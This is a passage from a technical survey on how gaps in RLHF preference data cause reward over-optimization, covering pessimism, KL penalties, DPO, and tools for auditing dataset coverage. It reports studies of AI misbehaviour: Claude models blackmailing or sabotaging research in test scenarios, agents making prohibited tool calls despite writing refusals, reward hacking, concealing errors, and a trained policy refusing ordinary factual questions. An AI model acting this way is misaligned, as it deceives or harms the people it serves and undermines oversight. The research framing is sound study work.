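The resulting loss, relative to the best policy, provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, provided the dataset covers the best policy, even if it doesn't cover the others.

Maximum likelihood has no such guarantee, as they show with an example of four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The true weight is −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. A third feature is always zero and is included only so that the weights sum to zero. Annotators compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once, and they never compare D with anything.

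| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

C is better than B by 1 point, but under the Bradley-Terry model B wins their single comparison 27% of the time. When B wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the allowed range permits, about 1.36 here if n is large. A then gets the highest score, so the developer chooses A, which is 1 point worse than D. Collecting more comparisons of A with B makes the estimate of the second weight more precise but gives no information about the first, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. An ordinary penalty on large weights wouldn't prevent the mistake, because A outscores D whenever the first weight is above zero.

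Pessimism avoids this error because the first weight is estimated from a single comparison. A very negative value remains plausible, so the cautious values of A and B are well below zero. D differs from C only in the second feature, on which the developer has n − 1 comparisons, so its cautious value approaches 0.1 as n grows. Pessimism therefore chooses D, the one response that never appeared in the data. D has no coverage when measured by response but almost perfect coverage when measured by feature, so whether pessimism blocks a new response depends on how coverage is measured.

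Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give bounds that put the two approaches side by side. They study rewards learned from numerical ratings, but this step of their argument takes the reward model's average error as given and doesn't depend on how the developer obtained it. Let γ be that error, measured as a root mean square after removing any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. Then

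loss of the greedy policy ≤ 2γ × √(C_all − 1)

loss of the pessimistic policy ≤ 2γ × √(C_best − 1)

The greedy policy always gives the response with the highest score. C_best is the coefficient of the best policy. C_all is computed from the least likely response for each prompt, among those that some reward function under consideration would rank first. Suppose γ is 0.01, the reference model gives the best response 5% of the time, and a mistaken reward function could favor a response that the reference model gives one time in a million. The pessimistic bound is then 0.09 and the greedy bound is 20. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 20 rules nothing out, but it doesn't show that the greedy policy does badly.

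A better selection method doesn't remove the need for coverage either. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that every method of choosing a response with an imperfect reward model loses at least ¼ × √C times the model's root-mean-square error in some cases. With C = 20 and an error of 0.01, that is about 0.011. The upper bound for the pessimistic method is about eight times as large, so no method can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also prove that best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score, eventually gets worse as N grows, while a pessimistic version does not.

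### Why direct preference optimization needs more coverage

Direct preference optimization (DPO) samples no new responses during training. Its loss depends on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other. If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same, but the lost probability has to go to other responses, and the comparisons don't determine which ones.

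Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that this remains a problem even under an assumption more generous to DPO. They assume that the reward implied by the policy is nearly right, in absolute terms, on the responses that the reference model produces. Then they take three possible responses, of which the reference produces only the first two, and let the implied reward be slightly too low on both. Their combined probability under the trained policy is then

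e^(−error / τ)

and the third response receives the rest. With τ = 0.1 and an error of only 0.01, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability, although the reference never produces it and the ideal policy wouldn't either. Since the KL divergence from the reference is now infinite, so is the loss on the objective that DPO was supposed to optimize.

The infinity comes from giving the third response a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model sampled without top-p or similar restrictions gives every response some probability. If the reference probability were one in a billion, that response would add only about 1.7 to the KL divergence and, at τ = 0.1, about 0.17 to the penalty. The danger is that 9.5% of responses could then be of a kind that nobody evaluated, and their true quality could be anything.

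Reinforcement learning with a reward model can manage with less coverage, for two reasons. Training samples responses from the current policy, so if the policy starts to produce something the reference rarely does, the KL penalty applies to it directly. (This is what "online" means here; nobody needs to label the new responses.) And developers usually clip or normalize the scores, so no response can earn an unlimited reward. Suppose all scores lie between −R and R. The reference model has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so the optimal policy must gain at least as much reward over the reference as it pays in penalty. It can gain at most 2R, which means that

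KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ 2R / τ

Song and colleagues therefore require the dataset to cover only the policies within this distance of the reference, whereas DPO requires it to cover every policy.

How much optimization can increase the share of responses that fall in a gap depends on τ. The formula for the optimal policy implies that no response can become more than e^(2R/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference model. With R = 1 and τ = 1, that factor is 7.4, so a gap that makes up 1% of the reference model's responses can grow to at most about 7%. With τ = 0.1, the factor is 485 million, so the bound still holds but offers little protection.

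Song and colleagues test the idea with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on responses sampled from the current policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged HyPO's win rate to be 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 rather than 69. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. HyPO's win rate on summarization was still lower than that of full reinforcement learning. When Llama 3 8B was trained for general chat, DPO lowered its average MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Since the penalty is the main difference between the methods, these results support the proposed mechanism. But the experiments didn't vary the dataset's coverage, so they don't show that coverage explains the improvement.

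DPO's tendency to move probability toward uncompared responses can also help. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose annotators compare only the first two and prefer the second. If the reward is linear in these features, the third must be better still, because moving from the second to the third repeats the change in features from the first to the second. The right policy then lowers the probability of both compared responses and raises that of the third. Whether this extrapolation is correct depends on whether the features capture what people care about.

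### How well the KL penalty keeps a policy out of a gap

The selection example extends to a policy trained with a KL penalty. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are uncovered, true quality is equal everywhere, and the score errors are again normal, with standard deviations of 1 in the gap and 0.1 outside it. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/τ). For normal errors with standard deviation s, this factor averages e^(s²/(2τ²)). The averages inside and outside the gap determine what share of the trained policy's responses fall in it.

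| Strength of the KL penalty, τ | Share of responses in the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

The penalty works well at first but fails abruptly as τ decreases. In this example, more than half of the policy's responses fall in the gap once τ is below about a third of the standard deviation of the errors there. The size of the gap has little effect on this threshold. If only one response in a million were uncovered, the threshold would drop from 0.33 to 0.19 standard deviations. To choose a safe τ, a developer therefore mainly needs to know how large the errors in the gap are, which can't be measured with held-out comparisons from the same dataset.

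The KL penalty is weak here because it grows with the logarithm of the change in probability, while the coverage coefficient grows with the change itself. If the reference policy gives a response once in a million times, raising its probability to 10% produces a KL divergence of about 1.1 but raises the coverage coefficient to about 10,000. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy would make this change if the reward model overrated the response by only about 1.2 points.

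Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for the penalty used in InstructGPT, since staying close to the original model is a rough form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak to have the effect of pessimism, and Song and colleagues conjecture the same. The critics' view fits the numbers better, since the penalty discourages rare responses, but not in proportion to the uncertainty that their rarity implies.

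Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals C(π) − 1. For the one-in-a-million response, that penalty would be about 10,000, whereas the KL divergence is only 1.1. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO and has a single-policy guarantee. It uses the reference model's probabilities as a crude stand-in for the reward model's uncertainty, which avoids estimating that uncertainty directly. But it penalizes an unusual response that the reward model can score accurately as heavily as an equally rare one that it can't.

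The KL penalty's effect also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, with a 1/t² chance of an error above t. A policy could then shift 1% of its probability to responses overrated by at least 1,000 points, which the reference produces once in a million times. This would raise the average score by about 10 or more at a KL divergence of only 0.08, while the other 99% of responses, and so the policy's overall quality, would stay about the same. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same shift would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can let the score rise without a gain in quality despite the penalty, and that light-tailed errors leave room for real improvement as the penalty is relaxed. The reward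 models they measured looked light-tailed, which makes runaway scores less of a concern. But the errors in the table above are also light-tailed, and the policy still ends up in the gap.

Another weakness is that the penalty measures distance from the reference model, but the dataset may have come from somewhere else. Most of these theorems assume that the reference model generated the compared responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that if another language model generated them, its lower bound must use coverage by that model instead. For example, a developer might collect comparisons of responses from 17 other models, filter out everything involving personal data, and then train a policy whose reference model mentions personal data in 5% of its responses. Because the reference model already produces such responses, the policy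 can keep producing them at the same rate without increasing the KL divergence, even though the reward model was trained on no comparisons that involve them.

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that k such rounds with a penalty of τ should lead to the same optimal policy as one round with τ/k. Four rounds at τ = 1 would therefore end where a single round at 0.25 does, with 97% of responses in the gap. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference led to significantly higher true reward than a single stage of training. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes, which a formula for the final optimum does not describe. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) similarly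 finds that resets allow a strong penalty to preserve coverage without stalling progress. The calculations for the optimal policy may therefore overstate the problem for training that stops well before the optimum.

### What caution costs

Pessimism and the KL penalty also discourage good behavior that the preference comparisons don't cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), staying close to a weak reference model limits how good the policy can become, while loosening the KL penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

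In the concealment example, the policy's choice depends on the baseline. An honest answer had a helpfulness of 1.0 and a concealing one 0.9, and the comparisons left the weight on concealment undetermined. Suppose any weight from −5 to 5 is plausible. If the baseline is the honest answer, switching to the concealing one has a cautious value of −0.1 − 5 = −5.1, so the policy stays honest. If the baseline is the concealing answer, switching to the honest one has a cautious value of 0.1 − 5 = −4.9, so the policy keeps concealing. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline. That is statistically sensible, but pessimism then favors familiar behavior, which is safe only if that behavior was good.

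It is also hard to know how cautious to be. In the linear case, the matrix Σ shows which directions the comparisons cover. But a neural network learns its features during training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for one. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards also contains a term that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Lee and colleagues' pessimistic policy requires the developer to know the reference model's probabilities and an upper limit on the reward model's error. Developers can get the probabilities from their own model, but the limit depends partly on how closely the chosen type of reward model can match the true reward, which is usually unknown. If they set the limit too low, the guarantee fails, and if they set it too high, the policy stays close to well-covered responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable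 RLHF* (2025) offers one approximation for neural networks, which penalizes responses whose internal features are unusual relative to the fine-tuning data.

In their robot experiments, Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans to estimate how large the reward model's errors were, and set the strength of the search accordingly. On two tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, the robot kept 86–94% of the return it would have earned by imitating demonstrations with no search. This was the safest remedy they tested, and far better than hard search, which made the return collapse. But searching with the true reward would have raised the return on the drawer task from 898 to 1,090. The method also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the 100 pairs.

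## Failures observed in trained models

Over-optimization is training against a reward model past the point where true quality starts to fall. Studying it with human judges is expensive because they must judge quality at many points during training, so researchers usually use a large reward model instead of people. This gold reward model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Researchers can then score every response with both reward models and see where the scores diverge.

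### The original experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on preference labels from a gold reward model with 6 billion. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Wrong labels can't explain the fall, because the response with the higher gold score was labeled the winner in every pair.

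Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes the losses that build up with distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their results up to n = 60,000. By this formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

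Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once left it unchanged. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL distance from the initial policy.

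Gao and colleagues also asked what kind of error could make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimization then partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high, but true quality still rises with the proxy's score. If the noise varies as much as quality does, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. Independent noise can therefore explain why quality rises less than the proxy's score, but not why it declines. They expect the decline came mostly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops holding.

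That fits the coverage account, but they did not test it by adding comparisons where the proxy failed. They also found that β fell smoothly when they enlarged the proxy and kept the number of comparisons at 90,000, which complicates the account. A larger reward model apparently extrapolated better from the same amount of data, so the damage didn't depend on the dataset alone.

### Later versions of the curve

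True quality doesn't always fall as the proxy score rises. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. Gold reward leveled off and stayed roughly flat, and between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. With a much weaker penalty, gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty, which is plausible, but the run with the weaker penalty was exploratory.

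Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They start from a theoretical model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent, so comparisons reveal nothing about a response that nobody compared. The average gain over the starting policy then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

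where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the bound stops rising at a KL divergence of about 2.6 with 600 comparisons and about 8.7 with 300,000.

Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, showed a similar pattern. The peak gold reward grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), which doubles only when M goes from 1,000 to a trillion. The trend persisted when the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed a third of the labels. Random labeling errors therefore don't seem to produce the pattern, though systematic ones could behave differently. The experiments can't separate the effect of breadth from that of quantity, because each larger dataset also covered more prompts, from 2 to 1,000.

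The overoptimization curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods in the DPO family when GPT-4 win rates replace gold reward.

True quality can rise and then fall during training even when the reward doesn't come from a preference dataset. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks for each prompt. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Hiding a random half of the criteria at each training step raised the science score late in training by 7 points,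 without any new criteria. A rise and fall in true quality is therefore weak evidence that a preference dataset is missing comparisons.

### Telling a coverage gap from other causes

To attribute a failure to coverage, a researcher has to change which behaviors appear in the comparisons and keep everything else the same. Testing other possible causes requires different changes.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
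|---|---|---|
| Missing comparisons | Replace some pairs with pairs that differ in the failing behavior | The failure shrinks more than with an equal number of new ordinary pairs |
| Wrong labels | Relabel the same pairs | The failure shrinks without new pairs |
| A weak reward model | Train a larger or differently pretrained one on the same pairs | The failure shrinks without new data |
| Weak optimization | Keep the reward model and change how the policy trains | The reward model already preferred the good behavior, and the policy now learns it |
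| A faulty task reward, such as a test that accepts cheating | Fix or remove that reward and keep the comparisons | The failure disappears |

These causes can combine. For example, a failure might require both a gap in the preference data and a base model that scores the uncovered behavior incorrectly. A new base model that happened to score the behavior correctly would then remove the failure, even though the gap remained.

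In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) come close to isolating the effect of missing comparisons. They ran four rounds of training. In each, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained a new reward model on the labels. They then retrained the policy from the original checkpoint. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence, even when they trained the reward model only on the newest comparisons, and so on no more data than before. The labeler and type of reward model also stayed the same, so the main difference was which responses were compared. This is fairly direct evidence that poor coverage causes over-optimization.

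However, the policy had only 410 million parameters, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, so the amount of data also mattered. Weak optimization limited one variant, in which each round continued from the previous policy instead of the original checkpoint. Its reward models were learning from fresh comparisons, but the policy could not recover from earlier over-optimization because its outputs had become too uniform for training to find better ones.

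Zhang and colleagues' PRISM experiment also changed the candidates, but without a separate reward model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, did the reverse and changed only the labels. All nine of their reward models learned from the same 5,997 pairs. Many of these consisted of a response and a copy with one feature removed, such as its headers. The researchers shifted the labels on those pairs to make the feature more or less valuable, and predicted how much a policy would use it from

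change in feature ≈ κ × covariance of the feature with the change in reward

where κ depends on how long and how hard the policy trains. They left out two reward models that had made responses run to extreme lengths. For the rest, the forecast gave the right direction in all 20 cases where it was consistent across starting policies, and explained 82% of the change after 200 steps. Labels can therefore redirect a policy when coverage stays exactly the same.

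One bad response is rarely enough to tell whether poor coverage caused a reward model's error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer that a reward model scored above 99.8% of all responses. A detector flagged the answer as unlike the training data, probably because it ignored the required format. But the high score may have come from its long, step-by-step reasoning, which was familiar, rather than from the unfamiliar format. The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is also hard to diagnose, because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

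### Questions that have no answer

The policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* failed on questions about things that don't exist. Their training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rarely includes false premises or unanswerable questions. After training, the researchers asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. An honest response would have been that the policy couldn't verify them.

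Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama-based proxy did so only 17% and 30% of the time, but they also stopped answering ordinary factual questions. The Llama policy trained against the Llama-based proxy left 98% of these questions unanswered and got 2% right, down from 35% before training. Instead of answering, it typically explained how to look up the answer.

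Both proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs, but the Qwen-based one rewarded confident specifics and the Llama-based one rewarded displays of diligence. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the failures to these rewards, not to missing data. Both explanations could be true, because a shortage of relevant comparisons would let the base model influence what each proxy rewarded. But to match the proxies' accuracy, the researchers trained the Qwen-based one on 3,000 pairs and the Llama-based one on many more, so the amount of data could also have contributed to the difference. Adding a few hundred comparisons between honest and invented answers would show how much the shortage mattered, but the researchers did not try this.

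Both proxies had a related weakness, in that they gave an answer about the same score whether or not it adopted a user's wrong suggestion. Training did not make the policies much more or less likely to follow such suggestions. The covariance formula implies this result, since training should do little to change a behavior that neither affects the reward nor correlates with anything that does. A coverage gap leads to a growing failure only when the scores inside it happen to favor the wrong behavior.

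### From chat to tools

Developers built much of their safety training around chat, where the harm is usually in the answer, but an agent can also do harm by calling a tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models broke rules through tool calls on prompts they refused in text-only chat. Sometimes the model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited call anyway. Comparing the same prompts with and without tools shows that access to tools affects behavior, but it doesn't show that missing training data is the reason. The paper also points to pressure to complete the task as a cause.

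*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared policies trained on different kinds of threat. Policies trained to resist harmful user requests became better at resisting malicious content returned by tools, but still often failed. Policies trained on both kinds of threat did best. This supports the idea that gaps in coverage cause such failures, but the gaps were in the cases used to train the policy, not in the comparisons used to train a reward model.

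In the most detailed study, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios. They considered whether training had rewarded such behavior, whether it had spread from other training tasks, or whether safety training had a gap, and they favor the last explanation. Nearly all the safety data for those models was chat without tools, and the researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. One sign of this is that the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

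They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over three scenarios.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
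| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A simple coverage account does not easily explain this result. About 10,000 examples very close to the test had little effect, so covering the situation was not sufficient. It wasn't necessary either, since the advice chats put the user, not the AI, in the dilemma and involved no tools. Response quality made a large difference. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

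Training on scenarios close to the test also made progress look greater than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them. In experiments, the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit than those trained on scenarios like the test. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither targeted blackmail.

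A different experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of coverage. Kutasov and colleagues took existing reinforcement learning prompts, left the user's request unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that the task didn't need. They also made the system prompts more varied. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the test scenarios. Because the system prompts also changed, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the tool descriptions.

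Most of these experiments trained a policy on transcripts or documents, so they provide little evidence about gaps in a reward model. The exception is a failed attempt to use Anthropic's preference model to choose the training transcripts. The preference model worked worse than a filter that only checked whether the AI had behaved well. The researchers think it was poorly calibrated for these situations. A lack of agentic comparisons in its training data would explain that, but so would other faults in the model.

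Even with full access to its own training data, Anthropic could not identify a single cause in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It suspects that newer training environments have reduced the biased reasoning it found, and it acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe the misalignment was.

### When narrow data goes a long way

Training on one kind of task can also protect against failures on others. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defenses against attacks on AI agents using 55 tasks in a file system, then tested them on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. MAGE, an existing defense, reduced this to between 16% and 34%, and the paper's own method reduced it further in nearly every case. The attacks presumably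 had something in common across tools, so a list of tools missing from the training data would have overstated the gap in coverage.

Reward models can also generalize bad preferences to questions outside their training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful response was labeled as better. The models then also favored harmful answers to open-ended general questions, while training on a harmless control dataset had no such effect. The labels explain this failure better than a coverage gap does, even though the training pairs included none of those general questions. Adding new comparisons might help, but correcting the existing labels would address the cause.

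A policy can also fail to learn good behavior that its data contain. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train agents that work with tools. Safety training largely survived later training for helpfulness. But across all the training setups, safer agents were less helpful, and training for both goals at once produced another compromise between them. The agents didn't adopt strategies that were both safe and helpful, even though the dataset included them.

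## Measuring what a dataset leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, comparisons they set aside before training. This test can't reveal undercoverage because the held-out pairs come from the same prompts, models and filters as the training pairs. Any behavior missing from the training set is therefore also missing from the test set.

Even a behavior that is present but rare in the test set hardly affects measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of 10,000 held-out pairs differ in whether a response conceals an error, and the reward model gets all 20 wrong. Its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. At an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error on this test is about 0.5 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish the drop from chance.

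A test set can also be too easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach preferences about refusals or formatting but not subtle truthfulness. Held-out pairs with the same flaw wouldn't test for it either.

### Size, noise and similarity

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, looked for simple statistics to help developers compare preference datasets. They trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Larger training sets improved held-out accuracy somewhat, but often left RewardBench scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them. The content of the pairs apparently mattered more than their number. On safety tasks, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content,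 produced better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

Their second statistic measures how much accuracy reward models keep when a researcher deliberately reverses some labels. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, because random reversals weaken preferences but don't usually change their direction. If 80% of people prefer response A, the labels still favor A 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time after the reversals. A dataset can therefore tolerate a lot of noise and still have large gaps.

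The third statistic, the similarity between the two responses in each pair, comes closer to measuring coverage. Shen and colleagues measured it using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. HH-RLHF has many more pairs of near-duplicate responses than UltraFeedback. Training only on the less similar pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to the larger ones. But two responses can be dissimilar in topic, length or tone, so a low average similarity doesn't show that the responses in a dataset's pairs differ in any particular behavior.

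*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) adds a check on labels, which uses a separate reward model to score both responses in each pair and flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher. This check, too, can find faults only in pairs that are already in the dataset.

### Listing the differences between compared responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, work out which features differ between the compared responses, and so which preferences are measurable. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that approximates a long list of numbers by combining a few learned features. They convert each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learns 32 directions, v₁ to v₃₂, and approximates the difference as

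embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

On average, only four z values are nonzero for a given pair. A positive value means A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". To test the description, a second model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgments correlate significantly with the z values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. None of these steps uses labels, so a developer could run them before paying annotators and change the prompts or models if an important difference were missing.

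The method uses labels only in its last step, a regression that estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays constant. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, ranging from 93% on data from Arena, the public voting platform, to 30% on HH-RLHF.

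The 67% measures how well the listed features predict votes, not what share of the measurable features the list contains. A feature that annotators ignore adds nothing to the prediction, even if it varies. A feature that never varies also adds nothing, so a dataset with severe gaps could still score 100%.

The lists for PRISM and Community Alignment are more informative about coverage. Both datasets asked annotators to start conversations about values. In PRISM, responses mostly differ in style, tone and whether the model engages at all, for example by giving information about abortion or declining to. In Community Alignment, they differ in content, such as practical steps or advice about mindset, and optimism or criticism. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the candidates, which came from 21 independent models for PRISM and from one model told to be diverse for Community Alignment. The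 annotators' prompts differed too, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it fits the results that Zhang and colleagues got with identical prompts. (Milli worked on both studies.)

The lists also show how often each feature appears, which gives a rough idea of its coverage coefficient. In 4% of PRISM's pairs, the responses differ in substantive information about abortion. If the difference is the same size each time, the linear coefficient is 1/√0.04 = 5, and learning the feature's weight takes 25 times as many comparisons as for a feature that differs in every pair.

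A feature can be on the list and still be poorly covered for some prompts, because the list mostly doesn't account for them. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. About 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The dataset may have few comparisons where sustainability is relevant, so a reward model might apply the same penalty in answers to a question about home insulation.

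### The relabeled Arena data

In the Arena data, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 points, more than any other feature. In many pairs with a refusal, one response properly refuses and the other contains unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The other scores didn't change significantly.

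This is good evidence that the features can locate the pairs responsible for a known failure. But the problem was in the labels, not in coverage. The responses already differed in whether they refused, so reversing 1,000 labels was enough to fix it.

### What the feature list misses

Someone still has to notice which differences are missing from the list. The list's length also depends on how many features researchers choose to give the autoencoder. For Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features found 24 distinct ones, while one with 128 found 72. A feature missing from the shorter list may therefore still vary in the data. Features that appear in only a few pairs per thousand are probably missing from both lists, because representing them improves the autoencoder's reconstruction very little.

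Before the analysis, Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts, conversations of more than 2,048 tokens, and questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding. They did this partly because text embeddings probably don't capture correctness. But preference datasets often have few examples of long tasks or languages other than English, and an answer that conceals a bug can have nearly the same embedding as one that discloses it.

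The feature descriptions are fairly accurate. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features. However, 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features, which suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to match by chance.

### Distance from the compared responses

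A developer who already has a policy can measure how far its responses lie from those in the dataset. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Kumagae and Kaneko propose a similar measure, the respondent coverage gap, for language models that simulate survey participants. It finds the simulated set of answers nearest to each real person's full set, then compares that distance with the usual distances between people. All six language models they tested left some real people without a close match. Extending their idea to preference data would mean replacing the real people's answers with the policy's responses, and the simulated answers with the responses compared in the dataset.

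Measuring a new response's distance to the centroid, the average of all the training embeddings, takes less compute but can be badly misleading. If half the training responses sit at −1 on some scale and half at +1, the centroid is 0. A new response at 0 then has a distance of zero, even though every training response is 1 away from it.

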